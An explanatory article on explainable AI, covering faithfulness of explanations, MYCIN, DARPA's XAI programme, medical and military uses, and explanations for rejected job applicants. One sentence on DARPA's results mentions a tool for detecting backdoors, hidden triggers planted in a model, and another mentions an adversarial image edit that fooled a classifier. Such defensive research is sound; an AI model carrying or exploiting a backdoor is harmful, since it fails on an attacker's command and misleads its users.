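# Explainable AI: producing explanations along with predictions

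## What explainable AI is and where it came from

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for an artificial intelligence system's predictions along with the predictions themselves. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its own way of making predictions from examples. These programs can be very accurate even when their developers cannot follow how they reach an answer. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme called Explainable AI in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, gives the agency's definition of explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Under this definition, a system should help the user know when to rely on it, as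 well as justify individual answers.

### Learned models and the screening table

In this field, a model is a procedure that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. A feature might be a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. The prediction can be a number or a category, such as the label "cat" for a photograph, and doesn't have to be about the future. Engineers choose the general mathematical form of a learned model, and a training program sets the adjustable numbers in it using past cases with known answers, so nobody writes out the procedure by hand.

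In an article for DARPA (2017), John Launchbury, who then headed the agency's information office, described how to train a neural network, a model made of successive layers of arithmetic. Training starts with random numbers. The program runs an example through the layers, compares the result with the desired answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this with other examples 50,000 or 100,000 times. By the end, the layers stretch and squash the data enough to cleanly separate photographs of one person's face from photographs of another's.

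Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers only to reduce its errors, regardless of whether people can interpret the result. A single number may affect thousands of unrelated predictions and match no concept that people have a word for. An engineer can print out every number and still be unable to say why the network labelled a given photograph as it did.

The same terms apply to the screening table, a much smaller model invented as an example for comparing methods by hand. It scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and passes those with 50 or more. Its three yes-or-no features are whether the applicant has experience (E), has passed a skills test (T), and has no employment gap (G).

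| Favourable features present | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Rejected |
| E | 30 | Rejected |
| T | 30 | Rejected |
| G | 40 | Rejected |
| E and T | 80 | Passed |
| E and G | 45 | Rejected |
| T and G | 45 | Rejected |
| E, T and G | 90 | Passed |

The applicant who wants an explanation has none of the three, scores 20 and fails. Experience alone would add 10 points to the score, and so would the skills test alone, but together they would add 60. Neither is therefore worth a fixed number of points, which complicates explaining even a model this small.

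A screening table with three yes-or-no features has eight rows, one for each combination of answers. Each additional feature doubles the number of rows, so a table with thirty features would have more than a billion. A table that large would be a black box because nobody could understand it all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary functions. Even the eight-row table would be a black box to applicants if the employer kept it secret, although anyone who saw it could read it in a minute.

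### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Researchers can explain a model's predictions in two general ways. They can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read how it reaches each prediction, or they can leave the model as it is and use a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) associates the first approach, which it calls transparency, with the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanation with "what else can the model tell me?"

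A model can be readable in several ways. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. It calls a model decomposable if each component makes sense when analysed independently, and algorithmically transparent if people can examine the mathematics from input to output. The screening table is simulatable, but it is not very decomposable, because how much experience counts depends on the skills test. Rudin doubts that interpretability can have an all-purpose definition, since what helps a reader in one domain may be useless in another.

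Most of the literature is about post-hoc methods. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) attributes this to black boxes often outperforming their interpretable counterparts, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) also classifies most techniques for language models as post-hoc. The 2025 technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC uses the same distinction, with separate headings for post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable components.

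Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the behaviour of the whole model. A global explanation of the decisions in the screening table is that the model passes applicants who have both experience and the skills test, and rejects everyone else. A local explanation for the rejected applicant might be that the score stayed at 20 because all three favourable features were missing. A local explanation may not apply to other cases. Lack of experience alone explains the rejection of an applicant who has passed the test, but the applicant with none of the three features would still be rejected if they had experience, because their score would rise only to 30. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) notes that a post-hoc explanation may be valid only around one decision, or for some subset of the situations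 that a system can meet.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Suppose a recruiter is told that the applicant failed because of an employment gap. This explanation is plausible, and the scores give it some support, since closing the gap would raise this applicant's score from 20 to 40, more than any other single change. But it is unfaithful, because closing the gap doesn't turn a rejection into a pass in any row of the table.

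Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

A simple model can match another model's outputs without showing how that model works. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin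 objects to what ProPublica inferred about how COMPAS works, which leaves open whether the scores treat racial groups fairly.

Rudin draws the stronger conclusion from cases like this that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agreed with the model entirely, nobody would need the model. In the screening table, for example, an employer who only wants to pass or reject people could throw away the scores and keep the one-sentence rule. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations are approximations and lose information, but they conclude that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree and ask when an explanation is faithful enough for its use. They also treat the label "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Researchers had given that label to attention mechanisms, the parts of a language network that weight some words more heavily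 than others, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reveal the network's reasoning.

Researchers have no agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Nobody can observe a network's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures with differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validation as an open problem. *GFGE* (2026), which attempts a common framework, defines interpretability and explainability as capacities, but adds that these capacities guarantee neither fidelity to the model nor any benefit to the user.

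### From expert systems to statistical learning

The problem took a different form in the 1970s, when the leading programs contained rules from human specialists. MYCIN, one of these expert systems, advised doctors on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces one of MYCIN's rules in English: if the organism is Gram-negative and is a coccus (spherical), there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

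Because the program worked by such rules, it could print them as explanations. In one consultation, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor typed WHY, the program showed its current goal, which was to find the category of the organism, along with three facts already established about the organism and the rule that needed the missing fact. Typing WHY again showed the next goal up, which was to find the organism's identity. Typing HOW beside an established fact showed where it came from, either another rule or the doctor's own earlier answer.

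The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by project members, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team then realised that an English version would be useful to a physician. Almost ten years later, the group surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical consultation system.

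MYCIN's design came close to guaranteeing faithful explanations, because the program displayed the same rules it had used to produce its advice. But it had no record of why a rule held, meaning the medical mechanism that linked its conditions to its conclusion, so a student who did not already know the rule learned little from seeing it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA's programme, reports that early expert systems failed to gain adoption because expert users did not understand the reasoning behind the recommendations, so an accurate trace of a program's steps was evidently not enough for them.

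Rule-based systems lost ground for other reasons. They were expensive to build and too brittle for the complexity of the real world, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that founded the programme. Launchbury illustrates this with a race for driverless cars over 150 miles of desert. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles, partly because the vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. Five cars finished in 2005, which Launchbury credits to machine learning and its probabilistic handling of information. The gain in performance meant losing the readable trace, because a neural network's record of its steps is a long list of multiplications.

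### The three waves

DARPA divided the history of AI into three waves, labeled "describe", "recognize" and "explain" in its slides (DARPA, 2018). The first, from the 1960s to the 1980s, relied on handcrafted knowledge. Tax software is an example, since accountants and lawyers turn the tax code into rules for it. Such systems reason well about narrow problems but do not learn. The second wave, from the 1990s onward, used statistical learning to build systems that perceive and classify well after training on large amounts of data. The third wave was still emerging at the time.

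Launchbury called second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In one case, an engineer made changes invisible to people in a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% certainty. Even when a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a cat, the only explanation available is that "cat" had the highest calculated probability. A third-wave system would explain the label by citing the ears, paws and fur.

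It could do so, on DARPA's account, because it would build explanatory models of the things it deals with. In Launchbury's example, a statistical classifier may need 50,000 or 100,000 samples to learn handwritten characters. A system with a model of how the hand moves to form a zero or a four could learn from one or two, and could identify a new character by how well each movement accounts for it. The explanation would then be part of how the system recognises characters. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists XAI among a handful of programmes that DARPA expected to enable such systems.

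The scheme was partly a case for funding, and its boundaries are loose. Launchbury himself pointed out that first-wave methods had just done well in a contest to find software vulnerabilities. Large language models fit the scheme awkwardly because they are products of statistical learning but can answer the cat question in the third-wave manner, with a fluent list of features. That list may not reflect how the model arrived at "cat", and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations from such models can hide their failures.

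### DARPA's three strategies

The programme began in May 2017 with a four-year plan, and its teams were to build explanations and test them on users. It started from what DARPA's call described as an inherent tension between predictive accuracy and explainability. According to the call, deep learning often performed best but was hardest to explain, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were easier to explain but less accurate. A graph in the call showed this trade-off, with the explainability axis marked "notional". Rudin objected that the graph was not based on data and had no units on its axes, and that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant for well-organised data with meaningful features.

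DARPA proposed three strategies for getting more of both. One of them, deep explanation, changes a neural network's design or training so that it learns features people can recognise or outputs an explanation along with the prediction. The call suggested extending image-captioning methods so that a second network would learn to explain the first network's predictions. For the screening table, the system would return the score of 20 with a sentence about the missing experience and skills test.

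The interpretable models strategy replaces the opaque network with a model whose structure is readable from the start. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules learned from data, and models of cause and effect. An employer using this strategy would train a model limited to a few rules, and might obtain "pass if experience and skills test" directly.

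Model induction treats any existing model as a black box. The investigator submits inputs, records the outputs and infers a simpler model that behaves in approximately the same way. DARPA's call gave LIME, a 2016 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, as its example. Testing eight trial applicants would reveal the screening table's complete behavior. With a larger model, the investigator sees only a sample of the possible cases, and the inferred model may be wrong about the rest. DARPA also suggested that richer techniques might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, though these explanations might not be faithful to that reasoning.

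## What doctors and military operators need explanations for

DARPA designed its programme for end users, meaning people who depend on a system's recommendations or actions and therefore need to understand the reasons for them. Examples include an intelligence analyst, a drone operator, and a doctor who uses a risk score to decide which patients to admit to hospital. All of them may have to answer for a decision that a model influenced. But they make different decisions with different amounts of time, so an explanation that helps one may be useless to another.

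### The pneumonia study

One of the best-known arguments for explanations in medicine comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which would save money and spare low-risk patients the dangers of a hospital stay. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project's members considered them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead. This simpler method multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

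The worry began with another model in the project, a set of if-then rules learned from patient records. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The models had data on asthma and survival but not on intensive care, so they treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. A hospital that relied on such a model might have sent asthmatic patients home, where their risk would have been much higher.

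If the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too. The team knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the features, but rejected them because it had no way to find out what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could find its weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

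The decision reduced accuracy, which the researchers measured by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the gap was about 0.02.

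Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained newer models on the dataset with the smaller gap. It covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and describes each of them with 46 features. The models learned from 9,847 of the patients and produced these scores on the other 4,352:

| Model | Readable by a person? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | No | 0.846 |
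| LogitBoost (many small models combined) | No | 0.849 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with some pairs of features | Yes | 0.858 |

An additive model has a separate graph for each feature, showing how the predicted risk changes with that feature. The two additive models scored highest, but all five scores are within 0.015 of each other, and the comparison does not include a neural network.

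The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, two patterns the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the project, adds that the neural network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody knew because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. If so, fixing only the asthma problem would have left a dangerous model in use, and the team was right to reject the network.

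Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the care they receive. The model needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Its graphs are the same in both cases, and none of them shows intensive care. A reader needs medical knowledge to see that the asthma graph is suspicious and work out why.

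### The argument for requiring explanations

Some writers go further and argue that doctors should not use a model at all unless it comes with explanations of its predictions. Their argument has three main premises:

- Clinicians are responsible for their decisions, even when a model recommended them.
- A responsible clinician must be able to catch the model's errors, which requires seeing its reasons.
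- A clinician must inform patients well enough for them to consent to treatment, which requires reasons to pass on.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

The premise about responsibility does not settle how much a doctor must know about the model. Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for explanations treat an unexplained model as if it were making the decision alone. They find the case against fully autonomous black boxes compelling, but argue that a doctor who weighs an unexplained risk score along with an examination and laboratory results is still making the decision. They compare this with following clinical practice guidelines, which a doctor can do responsibly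 without having read every study behind them.

The pneumonia study best supports the premise about errors, but its researchers inspected a whole model before any patient depended on it. A doctor at the bedside is more likely to see an explanation of one prediction. Caruana and colleagues give an example from a second model, which estimated the chance that a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient the estimate was 93%, and the six largest contributions to the risk all came from drugs, including chemotherapy and drugs that suppress the immune system. A doctor could infer that the patient had a cancer that was not responding well to treatment, then check this against the medical record.

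Such an explanation is less useful when the doctor has no independent way to recognise a mistake. Blackman and Veerapen add that a seemingly rational explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether clinicians catch more errors when they see explanations.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect advanced AI systems to become more accurate and reliable than practitioners, which would give doctors a professional obligation to align their verdicts with the AI's. But they argue that if nobody can meaningfully follow a system's calculations, a doctor who defers to it has no reasons to share with the patient, so the two cannot reach a decision through a common understanding of the case.

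Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already give diagnoses without knowing the cause. Doctors may call a disease idiopathic, meaning it has no known cause, or diagnose it by ruling out the alternatives. Patients can still consent to treatment if they understand its likely benefits and harms. The comparison works less well for a patient who asks what in their own case led to the recommendation. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the diseases the tests ruled out, but a black box provides no such list.

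### Evidence that a model works

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that accuracy should come before explanation. London writes that medicine's knowledge of causes is still at an early stage, and that doctors routinely base decisions on observed associations. Even when researchers have a theory of why a treatment works, rigorous testing is often more reliable than the theory. Choosing a less accurate model because people can interpret it also harms patients, since a test that misses more disease or raises more false alarms leads to avoidable illness and death. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar argument about paracetamol and metformin, which doctors prescribe to great effect although nobody fully understands how they work.

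Critics answer that researchers often expect a drug's effects in a trial to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can perform worse in another hospital in the same city. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. This is a good reason to test models where doctors will use them, but a weaker reason to demand explanations, because explaining each prediction would not have made the images usable.

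In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam examine existing explanation methods and reach a conclusion close to London's. They discuss heat maps, which colour the parts of a medical image that most influenced a prediction. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but doctors must guess what the model detected there, and they may assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The researchers recommend thorough validation instead of explanations of single cases, but they still see a use for explanation methods when developers and auditors examine a model's overall behaviour.

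The pneumonia study shows how demanding that validation has to be. The neural network scored highly on records of patients whom hospitals had already treated, including asthmatic patients in intensive care. Testing it on more records of the same kind would have given the same result. The error would have caused deaths only after doctors began to change their decisions because of the model. Accuracy on past records is therefore weak evidence for a model that will change how patients are treated. Blackman and Veerapen also quote some critics of London, who make the related point that accurate predictions do not guarantee better health, partly because people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement.

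A trial in which doctors act on the model's advice avoids this problem, because any harm should appear in the patients' outcomes. But it also exposes patients to the model's errors. The pneumonia team was choosing a model for a clinical trial and wanted to find the dangerous patterns first, so it needed explanations as well as outcome testing.

The use of AI in breast cancer screening now has strong evidence from outcomes. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that using AI cut the radiologists'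 reading workload by 44%.

A hospital can rely on these results without knowing why the software gave a particular mammogram a high risk score, which is consistent with London's argument. But the trial did not compare explained with unexplained AI, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, which a radiologist could examine directly. A doctor can't check a pneumonia risk score this way, because it estimates the risk of a future death.

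### What the US regulator asks of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives weight to both explanation and validation. By law, some software that advises health professionals is a medical device under the agency's oversight, and some is exempt. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, describes how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

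- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

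The criterion about independent review in effect requires an explanation. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and validated it, which patients the data came from, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the individual patient and identify missing or unexpected data. These recommendations also apply to proprietary software, but they are not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in another way.

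In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA would still class it as a device because the doctor cannot tell exactly what information the program considered, whether the validation data were independent and representative, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

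Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it remains a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Explanation therefore partly substitutes for the agency's own review, since the FDA leaves more of the checking to doctors when they are able to do it. Developers of image-analysis software do not have this option, because a program that reads mammograms, for example, is a device however good its explanations are.

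The FDA also assumes that doctors need time to use an explanation. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the criterion about independent review, because a professional is unlikely to have time for one. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the same program predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and warns that it increases when they must act urgently.

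The FDA has yet to settle its approach to medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. In a discussion paper of 18 August, the agency asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

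### Analysts and operators

DARPA built its tests around two military jobs. In the first, an intelligence analyst works with software that searches large collections of video, images and text and flags events of interest, such as two trucks being loaded. The analyst must decide whether to report a flagged event as evidence and whether to investigate it further. Gunning and Aha say that the software often raises false alarms and can become less reliable as the data change. Even a correct detection may support or contradict the analyst's hypothesis. The analyst therefore needs a local explanation of the flagged event.

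An operator must decide whether to delegate a mission to an autonomous system such as a drone. The next mission may involve conditions the drone has never encountered, so the reason for one past manoeuvre is useful only if it helps the operator predict future behaviour. With the screening table, the analyst would ask why one applicant scored 20, while the operator would ask which applicants the table will pass.

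DARPA planned for the operator to receive explanations in a review after each mission. For example, a team at the Palo Alto Research Center was developing a map that divided a simulated drone's route into segments, with an explanation for each. Another of the team's tools would let users examine what the drone could do and predict how it would perform on a mission.

Analysts can often check an explanation against the footage, but operators can test their expectations only in a simulator or by sending the drone out. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is therefore especially dangerous for operators. It could lead an operator to delegate a mission that the system cannot handle and discover the mistake only during the mission.

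### What the DARPA programme found

The programme ended in 2021, according to XAITK, the website for its software toolkit. Eleven teams developed explainable systems: five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

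Gunning and Aha write that an automatic measure of explainability would have been convenient, but that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation is effective. The evaluators planned to measure how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system, how well they performed their task, and whether they could tell when to trust its advice. The experiments had four conditions:

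| Condition | What participants used |
|---|---|
| With explanation | The explainable system, with an explanation for every decision |
| Partial explanation | The same system, with parts of the explanations removed |
| Without explanation | The same system, with no explanations |
| Control | A leading conventional system that could not explain its decisions |

Comparing the same system with and without explanations shows what the explanations add. The control condition uses a conventional system because an explainable one might make worse predictions and leave users worse off overall, even if the explanations helped. The partial condition helps researchers find out which parts of an explanation are useful.

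Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing from July 2021, reports on the programme's studies, which had about 12,700 participants. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions, but this preference does not show that users made better decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for users to need help. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But the mental effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse.

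The briefing gives these conclusions but not the size of the effects. About 10,800 participants worked without supervision, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Researchers guided only about 1,900 through the experiments. The results are therefore better evidence of how people in general respond to explanations than of how trained operators respond on duty.

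At least one study involved professionals. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnoses of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that is common among battlefield injuries, by showing selected example images. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. This would help an operator, who needs to anticipate what a system will do, but it is less reassuring for a doctor, who may be able to predict the algorithm's answer without being able to tell whether it is right.

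Other results were useful mainly to developers. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was relying on the kind of visual evidence it had learned from, and to correct its answer if it was not. This raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on images of aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% on images of birds. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "backdoors", hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model to make it fail on command. As of September 2020, a person using the tool outperformed the automated detection systems.

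The Berkeley team also let people give written advice to a self-driving car, reversing the usual direction of explanation. Turek reports that this improved safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. Greater trust helps someone decide whether to delegate a task only if the system deserves it.

### Military policy and the problem of time

US defence policy emphasises understanding a system more than explaining each of its decisions. In February 2020, the Department of Defense adopted ethical principles that require its AI to be "traceable". Relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. Good records and training could satisfy much of this principle even if nobody could explain a particular output.

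The department has a separate policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand and for clear feedback on the system's status. But it does not require a person to approve every target, so the human judgement may come before the weapon is activated.

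The directive generally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It exempts some human-supervised defensive systems, including those that protect bases and ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually.

A common objection to explainable AI in the military is that users in combat have no time to read explanations. An operator of these defensive systems may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The FDA makes the same assumption about medical emergencies, and DARPA's finding about mental effort suggests that reading an explanation could interfere with the task.

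The objection is convincing for explanations shown during an urgent decision, but much less so for those given to an analyst who can spend an hour on a flagged event, or to an operator who reviews one mission before assigning the next. With the fastest weapons, explanations are mainly useful to the people who test the system, set the rules for its use and investigate its failures. The operator needs to have learned in advance when to switch the system on and what a malfunction looks like.

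| Role | Question asked | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Team preparing a model for hospital use | Has the model learned any patterns that could endanger patients? | Repair it, reject it or put it into a trial |
| Doctor treating a patient | What led to this prediction, and how well does the model work for similar patients? | Follow or override the advice, and inform the patient |
| Medical regulator | Can professionals check the software's advice for themselves? | Exempt the software or regulate it as a device |
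| Intelligence analyst | Why did the system flag this event? | Report it, investigate further or discard it |
| Operator assigning missions | Under what conditions will the system succeed or fail? | Delegate the mission or keep control |
| Operator supervising a fast defensive weapon | Is the system working normally, in conditions that it can handle? | Leave it on or switch it off |

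## What people rejected by an automated decision are owed

People who apply for a job or a loan are in a weaker position than doctors or military operators who use a model's output in their own work, because somebody else chose the model and runs it. Applicants often cannot see what data it used, and the company that could explain a rejection has little incentive to do so, since the explanation could support a complaint. What applicants learn therefore depends heavily on what the law lets them demand.

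### How hiring software ranks and filters applicants

Hiring software can filter applicants or rank them. A filter removes anyone who fails a set condition, for example by giving the wrong answer to a "knockout question" about qualifications. A ranking tool scores each application on how well it fits the job and lists the highest scores first. Applicants near the bottom may never receive a formal rejection, because the recruiter fills the job before reaching them.

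If the employer uses the screening table as a filter, an employment gap never changes the result. If the employer interviews only the highest scorers, an applicant who has experience and passed the skills test but has a gap scores 80 and ranks below everyone with 90. An explanation of the pass mark would leave out this effect of the gap.

*Humanless Resources*, an investigation published in July 2026 by the campaign group Privacy International, tested two commercial products that score CVs, Manatal and Talenteria. The group created ten identical job listings and ten test candidates with the same CV, and each candidate applied for one of the jobs. Both products gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description scored higher than CVs written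 by people, even though the ChatGPT CVs left out the names of employers and universities. The group found little or no explanation of how either product calculated its scores.

Two products are too few to show how common these faults are. But when scores vary like this, a list of the CV's weaknesses doesn't fully explain a rejection, because the same CV might have passed on another attempt.

### Correcting, contesting and doing better next time

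A rejected applicant may want to correct false data, contest the decision, or do better next time, and each of these requires different information.

Applicants need to see what the company recorded about them so they can correct false data. Suppose the applicant who scored 20 has experience and passed the skills test, but the employer's file shows neither. The correct score is 80, and the applicant should not have been rejected. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives similar examples from lending, such as an outdated employment status or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name.

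Applicants may also accept that the data are correct but dispute the decision. They then need evidence that the decision was wrong, which may be information the model didn't use. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes and early drafts.

Someone who wants to do better next time can treat the rejection as correct and ask what to change. A counterfactual explanation suits this purpose well because it describes what differences would have led to a different decision. The applicant who scored 20 would learn that they need both experience and the skills test, and would not waste effort on the employment gap. The advice must also be something the person can act on, such as cancelling a credit card, and not something they can't change, such as being younger.

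Counterfactuals are less useful for the other two purposes. They include only the features that would have to change, so a false entry elsewhere in a long credit file can go unnoticed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls them inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation, and proposes letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves.

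Freiesleben and colleagues prove a more general limit on common explanation methods. Suppose an explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve a borrower's chances. This seems wrong, and if it is, the model must make a mistake about some similar borrower, but it may still be right about this one. Almost every model makes some errors, so finding one about a similar borrower is not enough to overturn a decision.

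They argue that three kinds of evidence can be enough: false data, relevant facts that the model left out, and disagreement among equally good models. Such models can disagree because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts with. Suppose an employer trains ten models that are equally accurate overall, and seven would reject an applicant while three would pass them. The applicant's features can really support only one of these answers, so either seven models are wrong or three are. An employer who picked a model at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about this applicant. That is a good reason to review the rejection, but it does not prove the rejection wrong, since the three may be the mistaken ones.

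### What recruiters and auditors need

To decide how much weight to give a score, recruiters need to know which parts of the application affected it, what the software tends to miss, and whether a second attempt would give the same number. *Lost in Translation*, a paper on the role of explanations in law, makes a related distinction, describing reasons as a way to support due process and acknowledge human agency for the person judged, and as a means of improvement for the decision-maker.

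An auditor looking for discrimination has to compare many applicants, because a model could give every rejected woman a sensible reason and still reject women far more often than men. The auditor therefore needs results for each group, and preferably the ability to submit test applications. Privacy International kept its CVs identical to measure consistency, but an auditor could change only the name to see whether the score changed.

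The employment gap in the screening table would deserve an audit, because women more often take career breaks to care for children. The auditor would have to examine the ranking as well as pass rates, because the gap never decides who passes.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

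Article 15 lets people obtain the data that a company holds about them. People subject to an automated decision of this kind can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Scholars disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The regulation explicitly mentions such a right only in recital 71, a part of the introduction that helps readers interpret the binding articles. The recital's examples of automated decisions are the automatic refusal of online credit applications and recruitment without human intervention.

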